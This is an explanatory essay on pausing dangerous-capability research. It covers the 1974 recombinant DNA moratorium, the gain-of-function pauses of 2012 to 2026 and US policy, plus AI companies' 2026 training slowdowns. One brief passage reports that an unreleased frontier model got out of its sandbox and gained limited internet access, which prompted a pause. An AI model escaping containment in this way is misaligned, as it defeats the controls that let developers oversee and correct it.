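# Should research with dangerous capabilities pause until safety practices exist?

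## What research is in dispute, and what would it mean to pause it?

Some scientific research produces things that could harm very large numbers of people, such as a virus that spreads more easily than its natural relatives or a computer program that can break into protected systems. Since the 1970s, scientists, governments and companies have argued about what to do when such a capability exists, or is close, and nobody yet has a reliable way to contain it. One answer is to pause the work until there is a way. Biologists and governments have tried this several times, and AI companies began to try it in 2026.

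How far containment lags behind capability varies by field. Mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that all known life uses, does not exist yet, and the US government already refuses to fund its creation. Researchers can already alter pathogens and have laboratories for the work, but whether those laboratories contain the pathogens well enough is in dispute. In AI, a capability can appear before developers are ready for it. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a forthcoming model might have crossed the company's own "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skill, and that the company had slowed down to strengthen its safeguards. Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for improving AI models more slowly so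 that risk prevention has time to keep up.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. Its developer begins with pretraining, which adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well across an enormous body of writing. The developer then usually applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.

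### Dual-use and gain-of-function research

Dual-use research is research done for good ends whose results someone could also use to cause serious harm. For example, a team that works out how a virus evades a vaccine, in order to improve the vaccine, has also learned something that could help someone make the vaccine fail. The World Health Organization (WHO), in its *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024), prefers the term "high-consequence research" and counts both accidental release and misuse among its dangers. The difference affects what a pause can do, because an accident requires the physical agent, while misuse may require only a published description, which locking a building does not protect against. A risk that arises from the spread of true information is usually called an information hazard.

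Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Taken literally, the term covers a lot of harmless biology, such as altering bacteria to make human insulin. In this dispute it means research that makes a pathogen more dangerous, and WHO uses it only in that sense. Scientists do such work to help predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines and other countermeasures, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. In a typical project, scientists would alter a bird influenza virus to learn whether it could start to spread among mammals, so that health agencies know which changes to watch for in the wild.

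US policy now singles out a narrower category, dangerous gain-of-function research, and has barred it from federal funding since 20 July 2026. The United States Government (2026) defines it by a test in two halves. The research must aim at, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
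- weakening natural immunity to the agent, or a vaccine against it;
- making the agent resistant to treatment, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
- bringing back an eradicated or extinct agent.

The research must also be capable of serious harm to society, such as a surge of patients large enough to impair the health system. This requirement often decides whether the ban applies. For example, virologists often adapt a virus to laboratory mice, which changes its host range. Whether the ban covers such a project depends on a forecast of what the altered virus could do outside the lab. A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that experts think has a non-trivial chance of reaching one of the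 outcomes. This work can still get federal money if an independent review body finds that it doesn't meet the full definition. The ban mostly excludes purely computational work.

### Containment, biosafety and biosecurity

Containment means the equipment, buildings, rules and training that keep a dangerous agent or system from getting out. In a biology laboratory, it ranges from the cabinet where a researcher opens a sample, which uses controlled airflow to keep particles out of the room, to the design of the building. The rough counterpart in AI development is the sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presents sandboxes as the company's way to contain models during research. Sandboxes can fail, however. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training after an unreleased model got out of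 one.

Biosafety protects against accidental release, and biosecurity protects against theft or deliberate misuse. It is a biosafety failure if a technician catches an infection from a sample, and a biosecurity failure if the technician takes the sample out to sell it. WHO treats the two as inseparable, and their measures overlap a good deal. For example, an accurate freezer inventory lets staff detect a missing vial whether it was lost or stolen.

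Laboratories grade their containment by four biosafety levels. The table follows *Biosafety Levels*, a guide from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. The examples for the lower three levels come from *What Are Biosafety Levels?*, an article in the trade magazine Lab Manager.

| Level | Agents it is for | Typical features | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | Basic hygiene and surfaces that are easy to clean | Harmless strains of *E. coli* |
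| 2 | Moderate-risk agents that are hazardous if inhaled, swallowed or in contact with skin | Self-closing, locking doors; eyewash stations; access to equipment for decontaminating waste | HIV, *Salmonella* |
| 3 | Agents that may travel through the air and kill people who inhale them | All experiments inside safety cabinets or sealed enclosures; air flows inward from the corridors | Tuberculosis, West Nile virus |
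| 4 | Agents with a high risk of airborne laboratory infection and life-threatening disease, with no vaccine or treatment | An isolated zone or separate building; sealed cabinets, or full-body suits with their own air supply | Marburg virus |

Assessors set a biosafety level through a risk assessment, and as Lab Manager points out, the same organism can require different levels depending on the procedure, the volume and the concentration. They have decades of experience with familiar bacteria, but for a virus that someone proposes to alter, they have to estimate properties that nobody has measured, since measuring them is often the purpose of the experiment.

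Pathogen research already has detailed safety practices. Most calls for a pause are based on the claim that these practices are not reliable enough for a pathogen that could start a pandemic after a single escape.

### Moratoria, funding pauses, bans and publication delays

A moratorium is a temporary halt to a defined kind of research. In a voluntary moratorium, the researchers agree among themselves to stop, as molecular biologists did in 1974. Researchers can do this within weeks and without a law, but the agreement binds only those who accept it.

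A funding pause withholds public money, so it does not stop research paid for by private or foreign funders. The 2026 US policy has this limit, even though its central prohibition is permanent. The United States Government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research by American organisations would require a new statute. However, institutions that take federal life-sciences money must report any dangerous gain-of-function work they do with other funds, and violators can lose their eligibility for federal grants for up to five years. The policy strongly encourages, but does not require, institutions that take no federal money to set up similar oversight.

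A legal ban applies to everyone in a country, regardless of who funds their research, but doesn't cover research in other countries. Those who break it face penalties. Either a legislature must pass the ban or a regulator must already have the power to impose it.

Delaying publication differs from pausing research because the experiment has already taken place. Authors or editors withhold some or all of the results, which may slow down someone who wants to misuse them. The delay does not prevent an accident in the laboratory that did the work, which may still have the agent.

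### The four parts of a pause

Whatever its legal form, a pause needs a scope, a trigger, an authority and an exit condition.

The seven outcomes above are an attempt to define the scope of a pause by the results of research, whereas earlier US policy relied more on lists. If the scope is too broad, the pause stops useful work, but if it is too narrow, researchers may redescribe their projects to avoid it.

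A pause's trigger is the event or finding that starts it. OpenAI acted in August 2026 after a security incident and a worrying test result. Anthropic delayed training its next model that autumn without an incident to prompt it, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

The authority is whoever can order and enforce the halt. A president can direct federal agencies to stop funding research, while a company can stop only its own research. At a company, the same people usually decide to stop, set the terms for restarting and judge whether they have met those terms.

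A pause's exit condition is what someone must show, and to whom, before the research may resume. An executive order of May 2025 suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. Under the 2026 policy, that suspension lasts until agencies have issued their guidance and the new review bodies exist. The United States Government allowed 90 days for setting up the independent review body and 180 days for the agencies' guidance, which runs to mid-January 2027. An outsider can check these conditions, and they are purely administrative. They require a competent reviewer to be in place but don't require any laboratory to become safer.

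Under the policy, research that meets the full definition should not go ahead "in any circumstance". Better containment would therefore not restore its funding, although officials must review the policy at least every four years. The US government has in effect permanently refused to fund this research, while pausing the doubtful cases.

"Pause until safety practices exist" gives only a loose condition for ending a pause, since it leaves open which practices would count and who would have to be satisfied. It doesn't specify what research the pause would cover, what would trigger it, or who would have the authority to impose it. Two people could both endorse the phrase while one has in mind a two-month halt to a few influenza experiments and the other a worldwide end to a branch of virology.

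### The argument for pausing

Stripped down, the case for a pause runs as follows.

1. The research could produce something capable of mass harm, through accident or misuse.
2. Existing containment is not reliable enough to prevent that harm.
3. People can develop better containment while the research is stopped.
4. A pause would stop most of the research and not merely move it.
5. The harm avoided by waiting is greater than the good that the research would have done in the meantime.
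6. Therefore the research should stop until better containment exists.

Critics who think the danger is small reject premise 1 or premise 2. They may doubt that an altered virus would spread among people as it does among laboratory animals, or argue that escapes from the best laboratories are too rare to justify a pause. These are largely questions of fact, though the data are limited.

Those who stress the benefits deny premise 5. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said of the 2026 policy that shutting down the research it covers would hamper the country's response to infectious disease. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the United States should invest in facilities and training to make the research safe rather than take the risk of prohibiting it. Segal's proposal also points to a weakness in premise 5, which compares waiting only with carrying on unchanged.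 If laboratories could improve their containment just as quickly while they kept working, a pause would have to be better than that option too.

One objection to premise 4 is that a pause would displace the research, moving it to places, funders or people the pause does not cover. This could leave the world worse off if the new hosts are less careful. But displacement can be as much a reason to widen the pause, if that is achievable, as to continue the research.

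One objection to Premise 3 is that people learn safety only by doing the work. Engineers often find out how a system fails by running it, and nobody can fully test a containment method against an agent that does not exist. Defenders of a pause can answer that researchers can learn much of the same lesson from harmless substitutes or smaller versions. OpenAI did roughly this in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and used smaller ones to test its safeguards.

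People combine these positions. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. The first two reasons bear on premises 4 and 5. The third bears on premise 2, and Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it. He still wants the field to slow down, which makes sense if safeguards can keep up with capabilities only at a slower pace.

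Whether a pause satisfies premise 5 also depends on its scope. Halting a handful of experiments on the most transmissible viruses could satisfy it fairly easily because few benefits would be lost, but halting all work on dangerous pathogens probably could not, because that would include the research behind many vaccines.

### The main pauses, 1974 to 2026

- **July 1974:** Molecular biologists call for a voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, which join genetic material from different organisms.
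- **January 2012:** Influenza researchers voluntarily halt work on making H5N1 bird flu more transmissible.
- **October 2014:** The US government pauses funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.
- **May 2025:** A US executive order suspends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.
- **July 2026:** The United States Government makes the funding ban standing policy.
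- **August 2026:** OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.
- **20 September to 1 October 2026:** OpenAI halts training and evaluation of its most capable models after one gains limited internet access.
- **November 2026:** Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks, extendable if necessary according to Lotz, in pretraining its next model.

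## Did the first pause, on recombinant DNA, work?

The 1974 moratorium grew out of an experiment planned by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. In 1971 his laboratory was preparing to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to bacterial DNA. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. When Mertz described the plan on a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that such bacteria might carry tumour genes into people. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed putting the DNA into *E. coli*, according to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Donald Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research, for most of the controversy.

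Then the technique became easy. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague found an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the cut ends stick to those of any other DNA it has cut. Within a year Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had used the enzyme to combine antibiotic-resistance genes in plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another. Boyer described the work at a conference in June 1973, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy put Berg in charge.

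In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One was making plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making abilities they lacked. The other was linking DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself. For experiments joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, they asked only that scientists think carefully first. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year.

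The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The deferral would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or had adequate methods for preventing the molecules' spread. Nobody had the power to enforce the moratorium, but Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that researchers universally observed it, although many disliked it.

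### Matching containment to estimated risk

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. On the second day James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for the pause to end. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

Few new data had arrived by the time of the Asilomar meeting. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) conceded in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the hazards had proved extremely difficult to evaluate, and the safer bacteria they hoped to use were still under development. Read strictly, the field had met neither half of its condition for ending the pause. By the end of the meeting, however, it had a scheme for working while the risks remained unknown.

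Under the scheme, containment was to match the estimated risk of each experiment as closely as possible. Physical barriers, such as safety cabinets and air locks, keep organisms inside the laboratory. To limit what an organism could do if it got out, researchers would also use biological barriers: weakened bacteria that could not survive in nature, and vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry new DNA into a cell) that could grow only in particular hosts. The table simplifies the scheme that Berg and colleagues set out.

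| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Physical barriers | Hosts and vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Access for staff only; safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols | Existing ones, until safer ones become available |
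| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, air pressure below that outside | Ones much less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that could produce an agent of severe disease or ecological disruption | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested ones whose growth stays confined to the laboratory |
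| Too high for now | Copying DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, or toxin genes | None adequate | None adequate |

The meeting lifted the pause only in part, as the last row shows. The standards for the other rows were to start strict and change as knowledge grew.

Weakened host bacteria made this compromise possible. Physical containment depends on people following procedures, and the organisers accepted that it could reduce the chance of an escape but not eliminate it. Bacteria that die outside the laboratory give some protection even after a mistake. Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge molecular biologist, argued for the idea so effectively that a group of virus specialists stayed up to design a safer vector on paper.

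The weakness was that the risks had to be estimated. Fredrickson describes one working group that assigned experiments to hazard classes more or less arbitrarily, because the experiments that could have measured the risks were the ones suspected of being dangerous. The people making the estimates also had an interest in the outcome. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a case study for an institute concerned with risks from AI, reports that Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed colleagues judging their own experiments safe while doubting the safety of other people's.

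On the last morning the participants agreed overwhelmingly that work should proceed with safeguards and that the pause was over. Four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the full statement.

### The 1976 guidelines and their relaxation

NIH's new advisory committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the meeting ended. NIH (1976) released full guidelines on 23 June the following year. The guidelines combined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, with three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. EK1 meant the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel. EK2 required strains altered so that only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the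 laboratory. EK3 added a safety test, feeding the bacteria to animals. At the EK2 rate, a spill of a billion bacteria would leave about ten survivors, so the size of an experiment still mattered.

The guidelines bound only research that NIH supported, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) noted. Legislators proposed broader controls, but Congress passed none.

The rules loosened as evidence came in. In 1977, scientists at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, dismissed the fear that E. coli K-12 might turn into a dangerous gut pathogen. NIH greatly eased containment for work with K-12 in January 1979, according to a library note on *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary on the exemption of E. coli*, and relaxed the rules further in the early 1980s. By 1995, according to Berg and Singer's *The recombinant DNA controversy*, most recombinant DNA experiments needed no regulatory approval,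 and good high schools taught some of them.

Relaxing the rules took longer than it had to. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH committee, wrote in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the 1976 guidelines lacked a clear process for revision, so proposals to relax a rule could look like proposals to break it. He estimated that Asilomar and the committee caused a total delay of two or three years at most.

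### Success or false alarm?

Berg wrote that after hundreds of millions of experiments there had been "no documented hazard to public health" from recombinant DNA technology. Taken alone, this record could equally mean that containment worked or that the organisms were harmless and containment did nothing. Berg thought the people who saw no risk in 1975 had turned out to be right.

Evidence about escapes could help show whether the precautions prevented harm or the bacteria were harmless anyway. If engineered bacteria often escaped during the strict years and nobody fell ill, they were probably harmless. The lack of illness is much weaker evidence of that if they rarely escaped. Grace suggested looking at how often harmless organisms escaped after Asilomar, but did not investigate it.

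The relaxation of the rules provides a better test. If strict containment had been preventing harm, some harm should have appeared once laboratories dropped it, but none did over decades of work in far more laboratories. However, regulators loosened the rules first where they expected the least danger, so this test shows little about the experiments in the table's last row.

Biologists also learned why the original fears were exaggerated. They found that genes move between species in nature, so the laboratory combinations were less novel than they had seemed. Most animal genes also contain interruptions that a cell has to edit out before it can make the protein. Bacteria lack the machinery to do this, so a bacterium carrying a natural animal gene would seldom make the animal's protein.

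Together these findings make it very likely that the pause averted no disaster. It could still have been justified, since a small chance of a very large harm can justify a short delay. Walters argued that nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm, and this seems right for the field as a whole, though there was some reassuring evidence. Millions of people had received polio vaccine before anyone knew that some lots contained SV40, and attendees at a meeting in January 1973 heard that the available data showed no change in the recipients' cancer rates. At Asilomar, two British bacteriologists presented experiments suggesting that K-12 rarely passed plasmids to other gut bacteria.

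The seven-month pause is easier to defend than the years of strict rules after it. The pause was short, covered few experiments and gave the field time to work out graded containment. Fredrickson wrote in his memoir that the rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". Asilomar's participants did produce a good design during the pause, which partly supports the premise that people can develop better containment while research stops. But finding out how much containment the work needed required experiments.

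It is much less clear whether the safeguards would have worked against a real danger. The weakened bacteria later proved hardier than their makers had believed. Grace imagines organisms escaping about once a month, with precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. The precautions would halve the problem if the organism caused a brief stomach ache, but if it could destroy civilisation, they would only delay the disaster by about a month. The episode is good evidence that scientists can stop and then restart under rules, but not that such rules would contain something truly dangerous.

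### Who and what the meeting left out

Berg chose the meeting's participants, and nearly all of them were molecular biologists who wanted to go on with the work. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, argued in an open letter that the field could not regulate itself wisely and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. A fiftieth-anniversary essay republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, argues that this kind of self-regulation protects scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually creates distrust.

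Berg replied that the scientists won public trust because they had raised the alarm about their own work, and that journalists made up more than a tenth of the participants. His reply has some merit, but the journalists had agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended, and reporting on a decision is different from taking part in it. NIH partly conceded the critics' point in late 1978, when it added members with a wider range of views to its advisory committee.

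David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, also ruled out discussion of military uses and of the genetic engineering of humans. Berg and Singer later said that the organisers left these topics out deliberately, because time was short and such applications were speculative. That was reasonable for a three-and-a-half-day meeting, but it meant that the scheme addressed biosafety and hardly touched biosecurity, the prevention of deliberate misuse. Its weakened hosts, for example, offered little protection against someone who intended to put the same genes into a stronger host.

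Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, four months after both men had signed the moratorium letter, according to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. The moratorium covered only experiments, so the application did not breach it. But most people at Asilomar did not know about the application, and Berg, who did, worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety.

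Cohen said he would make no money from the patent, and later that Stanford would require companies that licensed it to follow the NIH guidelines. The second point was somewhat persuasive, because the guidelines did not otherwise bind companies. But Stanford's own licensing manager had written in 1974 that the main safeguard was scientists' conduct, not patents.

Yi also shows that the earlier restraint put Mertz and Berg at a disadvantage. In 1972 Mertz made recombinant molecules containing SV40 genes and then destroyed them instead of putting them into bacteria. Berg's suspension of that work gave Cohen and Boyer an opening to develop gene cloning with other materials, and the patent named only them as inventors.

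### Why agreement came easily

Grace collects the conditions that participants and historians thought had helped:

- The field was small, and many of its most respected scientists supported the pause.
- NIH paid for most of the research and could make its guidelines a condition of funding.
- The organisers kept to scientific questions, and discussed the new science as well as its risks, which held people's interest.
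- A law professor frightened the participants on the last evening by explaining their legal liability if someone came to harm.
- Many feared that legislators would step in if they failed to agree.
- Few companies were yet involved.
- The presence of reporters made the meeting look less secretive.
- The 1973 meeting on tumour viruses, and a public mood suspicious of science, had already raised concern.

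NIH funding helps explain why laboratories followed the guidelines, but not why they observed the moratorium, which had no such backing. The small size of the field probably mattered more for the moratorium. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan recalled "a very tiny number of people" doing such work and said the tools are now cheap and widespread.

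Commercial competition soon tested the arrangement. In early 1977 a UCSF researcher trying to clone the rat insulin gene used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, apparently by mistake. Yi reports that the scientists kept working with the resulting bacteria for a time after they discovered the breach, then destroyed them. Boyer's new company, Genentech, instead built an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way because it contained no unknown animal DNA. In 1978 Genentech became the first to produce human insulin in bacteria.

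## How did the gain-of-function pauses begin and end?

The 2012 pause began after the experiments that prompted it had succeeded, whereas the 1974 moratorium stopped experiments that nobody had yet done. By late 2011, two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists often use as stand-ins for people in influenza research. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

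Both teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could ever start a human pandemic. The virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it almost never passed from one person to another, and some virologists thought it never would. The ferret results made a natural pandemic look more plausible. They also meant that laboratories now held viruses that might have some properties of a pandemic strain. The danger those viruses posed to people remained uncertain, since none of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died of it.

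### The voluntary halt of 2012

On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, used the journals *Nature* and *Science* to announce a 60-day pause. They promised not to make H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, and not to experiment with the live viruses that already did. They would keep measuring how well wild H5N1 strains could spread. The announcement came during a dispute over whether the journals should publish the two ferret papers in full.

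The signatories wrote that they needed to explain the benefits of the work and the precautions they took, and that governments and other organisations needed time to discuss it. They did not promise better containment. The pause was set to last 60 days, so it had no real condition for ending beyond the date. The discussion was far from finished when the 60 days ran out, and the halt went on for a year.

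Governments spent that year writing rules. In March 2012 the US government told its agencies to review any research they funded on 15 dangerous agents and toxins if it could produce any of seven results, such as greater transmissibility. WHO published safety recommendations for laboratories working with the altered viruses. Countries disagreed on how much containment was enough. Canada required biosafety level 4, whereas the Dutch and American teams had worked at level 3 with extra precautions.

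In January 2013, 40 researchers declared the pause over. They argued that a virus able to spread among mammals might emerge in nature anyway, so the benefits of studying one outweighed the risks. That had been just as true a year earlier. The main change was that several governments had looked at the research and decided on what terms to allow it. The researchers asked colleagues to hold off in countries that had not yet decided, including the United States, and in US-funded laboratories abroad. The US terms followed a month later. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the government released two documents on 21 February covering work with H5N1 and certain other pathogens and toxins.

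### The funding pause of 2014

In the summer of 2014, US government labs disclosed several safety lapses. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) put dozens of workers at risk by sending anthrax bacteria they thought they had killed to labs that weren't equipped for live anthrax. On the NIH campus, someone clearing out a storage room found forgotten, decades-old vials of smallpox virus. CDC then revealed that one of its labs had contaminated a sample of mild bird flu with H5N1 and sent it to another federal lab, where it killed the chickens in an experiment.

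Nobody fell ill, and none of the lapses happened in a gain-of-function experiment. They mattered to the dispute because defenders of the research had argued that the best laboratories were disciplined enough to do it safely, and most people would have counted the CDC's laboratories among the best.

On 17 October 2014 the White House announced that the government would not fund new projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. (SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.) It asked everyone already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whether or not they had federal funding. Researchers could still test most natural strains, and the head of a funding agency could exempt a project urgently needed for public health or national security.

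Francis Collins, who then directed NIH, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had made exceptions for ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. So many exceptions suggest that the pause's original scope was too wide. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so some researchers who wanted to test treatments were adapting the virus to mice, and the pause halted that work along with the experiments that had alarmed people.

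Critics thought the pause was too narrow in practice. In *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, an article in Reason magazine, Britschgi (2025) points out that NIH kept funding work on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China throughout the pause. Britschgi counts that work as gain-of-function research, but NIH officials maintained that it fell outside the pause because they did not expect it to produce more dangerous viruses. The disagreement is hard to settle because whether the pause applied depended on what a reviewer could reasonably expect beforehand, and the reviewer worked for the agency funding the project.

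In 2014 the government had set out how it would decide what came next, which the influenza researchers had not done. It commissioned a study of risks and benefits and asked an expert panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, for recommendations. In May 2016 the board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. In January 2017 the White House recommended a review procedure and said that an agency that adopted it would meet the requirements for lifting the pause. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted such a procedure on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day, after 38 months.

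The condition for ending the pause was a procedure for deciding which experiments to fund, and no laboratory had to show that it had become safer since the summer of 2014.

### The review rules of 2017 and 2024

The 2017 rules applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens." These were pathogens that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent, and that were likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. The rules did not cover vaccine development or the surveillance of natural strains.

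An HHS panel reviewed each project in the group against eight conditions. For example, the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future human pandemic, and there had to be no safer way to answer the same question equally well. The likely benefits had to justify the risks, and the researchers and their institution had to be able to do the work safely and respond quickly to an accident. That last requirement is probably the closest US policy has come to requiring safety practices before research begins, though it applied to one laboratory at a time and the panel had no fixed standard for judging whether a laboratory met it.

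According to Britschgi, the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. It approved H5N1 projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier, but the public did not learn of this until February 2019. Britschgi thinks the panel reviewed so few experiments because NIH seldom referred such work to it, not because few laboratories were doing it, since the panel never saw the Wuhan experiments.

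The rules also covered only federally funded research. When Boston University drew criticism in 2022 for an experiment with an altered coronavirus, its officials replied that the rules did not apply because the study had no federal funding, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for tighter controls, said the reforms that an NIH advisory board was then drafting did not go far enough.

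The Biden administration published a replacement policy in May 2024. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), which carries a report from *Science*, attributes the change to the COVID-19 pandemic and to concern about the US-funded studies in Wuhan. The policy would require special review for more experiments than before, but fewer than under a proposal from the previous year. It also combined two separate systems, one for dual-use research of concern and one for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus. He found it clearer and more specific than the old guidance but regretted that the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky research.

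The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, before anyone could find out whether the policy worked, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace it.

### The suspension of 2025

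In Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House listed "widespread mortality" and "an impaired public health system" as possible effects of unrestricted research, and accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous work with too little oversight. The order gave officials 120 days, until 2 September 2025, to produce a new policy, and dangerous gain-of-function research would stop in the meantime.

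NIH carried this out in two steps. Its *Implementation Update* (2025) of 7 May barred new applications for such research and withdrew the agency's instructions for the 2024 policy. A second *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 18 June, ended support for such research in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest at least until the new policy was in operation. Grant holders had until 30 June to check their own projects for anything NIH had missed. NIH said it would accept no requests for exceptions, which the 2014 pause had allowed.

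Supporters of tighter rules were pleased but wary. Lipsitch backed the order cautiously, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts thought its vague, broad wording could stop low-risk, high-benefit studies. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed some of the measures but warned that others threatened research that pandemic preparedness depends on.

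The worry about wording proved justified in July, when NIH announced it was suspending 40 projects. Britschgi reports that both critics and supporters of gain-of-function research disliked the list. It included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public, and almost no work on viruses. About half the projects concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* report. Tuberculosis spreads slowly, and antibiotics can treat it.

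Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a leading critic of the research, accused NIH's virology staff of nullifying the order by failing to report their own projects. He said that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the definition and should have been on the list. A literal reading of the definition is a simpler explanation for part of the list. Resistance to treatment is one of the seven outcomes, so someone who paid little attention to whether the result could harm society could easily have flagged a study of drug-resistant tuberculosis. That would not explain why the virus projects were missing, so this part of Ebright's complaint is harder to dismiss.

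The deadline of 2 September passed without a policy. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH until the agency let him go in August, told Britschgi there was no practical reason for the delay. He said officials had argued over how much the public would see and whether parts of government could bypass the process on national security grounds. The White House released the policy, dated 20 July, on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late.

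The suspension was supposed to last about four months but had become open-ended. Researchers whose projects had stopped could not shorten it, because it would end only when the government finished its own work.

### What the 2026 policy covers

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya (2026) called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. He also promised a risk-based system backed by strong enforcement.

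The seven outcomes at the centre of the policy are nearly the same as those in the US rules of March 2012, which appeared during the H5N1 halt. In 2012 they applied to 15 listed agents and led to a review, but they now apply to any biological agent, and research that meets the full definition is refused funding. The United States Government defines a biological agent as almost any microorganism, toxin or infectious material that can harm a living thing, spoil food or water, or damage equipment or natural resources.

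The 2025 order covered research that makes an agent more harmful or more transmissible and that "seeks or achieves" one of the outcomes. The policy also covers research with a substantial risk of achieving one, even if the research has another aim. It extends the outcome of making a human population more susceptible to include animals and plants.

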